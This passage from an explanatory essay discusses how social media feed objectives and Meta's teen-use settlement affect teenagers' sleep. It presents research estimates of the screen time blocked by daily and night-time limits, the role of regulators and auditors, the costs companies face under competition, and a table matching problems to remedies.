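A company's own data can't show whether someone who closed its app went to sleep or opened another app. Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, describes a research letter by Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and colleagues that shows how much this matters. They used records of teenagers' phone use from a large American study of child development to calculate what the rules in Meta's settlement would have blocked. They then applied the same rules to all five major platforms together.

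| Rule | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers affected by the two-hour daily limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users affected by the midnight to 6 a.m. block | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Use prevented on very late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

These figures are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that teenagers wouldn't get round the rules or move to another app. If some did switch, Meta's block would save them less than ten minutes of screen time on a late night, and perhaps none.

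Reducing screen time doesn't necessarily increase sleep either. In a separate paper, Hale and colleagues found that young people fell asleep over an hour later and slept at least 20 minutes less on nights when they used their phones more than usual. Comparing people with themselves rules out lasting differences between heavy and light users as the explanation, but people may still have used their phones more because they couldn't sleep.

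Regulators can collect this kind of evidence without access to any platform's data. British and Australian regulators already survey people about their experiences across online services, as Moehring and colleagues note, and could add questions about sleep, regret and activities people have given up. Such surveys would show whether users' lives are getting better or worse, but could rarely identify which company's ranking change was responsible. An auditor with access to company data could help, and Meta's settlement creates one. However, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a researcher's concern that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential.

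### Changing the objective when it stops working

An objective that works well at first can go wrong as people and the feed change. In his 2020 paper on community wellbeing, Stray proposed that companies involve the people affected, choose a metric with them, use it to manage staff or train the algorithm, then check the results and adapt. Facebook followed parts of this process when it switched to "meaningful social interactions". It surveyed users before choosing its weights, but then took years to correct the ones that rewarded angry political comments.

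Regular revision makes somebody more likely to notice such a problem, but it also lets a company drop a measure that has become embarrassing. This would be harder to hide if the company kept publishing the old measure for a year or two after each revision.

### What would it cost the company?

Some of these changes may eventually make up for their initial losses, as the long-run gains from Facebook's quality scores and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos suggest. But Moehring and colleagues point out that investors tend to reward growth every quarter, which makes waiting a year for such gains unattractive.

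A large penalty on time spent, by contrast, is meant to end sessions that would otherwise have earned money, though it may win some loyalty. The same is true of effective budgets and night-time limits. Holdouts and independent surveys cost comparatively little to run, but their results could be expensive if they showed that a profitable feature was harmful.

Competition makes it harder for a company to act alone. If it stops its feed at midnight and half its late-night users move to a rival, it loses all the revenue from that time while only the other half get any benefit. The rival gains data and advertising income. Common rules would spread the cost across all companies.

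Meta's settlement creates a financial incentive for this. About $5.3 billion of the $18 billion total depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and paying matching sums. Bansal and Hendrix report that Meta will also tighten its own limits if rivals accept equivalent rules. Keller (2026) says in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that she has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors. The arrangement could protect sleep better than Meta could alone, but it gives states a financial reason to prefer the rules Meta negotiated, even if others would work better.

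### Matching the remedy to the gap

| Gap | Options that address it |
|---|---|
| Clicks or minutes overstate what people value | Item surveys, quality scores, a cap on credit for watch time |
| The objective ignores what else people could do with their time | A price on time, a budget or a bedtime |
| People keep watching on impulse | Limits they choose in advance and can't easily override, protective defaults |
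| Too much of one kind of video causes harm | A fixed limit on the number shown |
| The company doesn't know a user's goals | Visible controls, questions at sign-up |
| Effects are slow, or too small for a launch test | Long holdouts with wellbeing surveys |
| Time or harm moves to other apps | Independent measurement across apps, common rules |
| The objective no longer fits people's lives | Regular revision, with the old measures still published |
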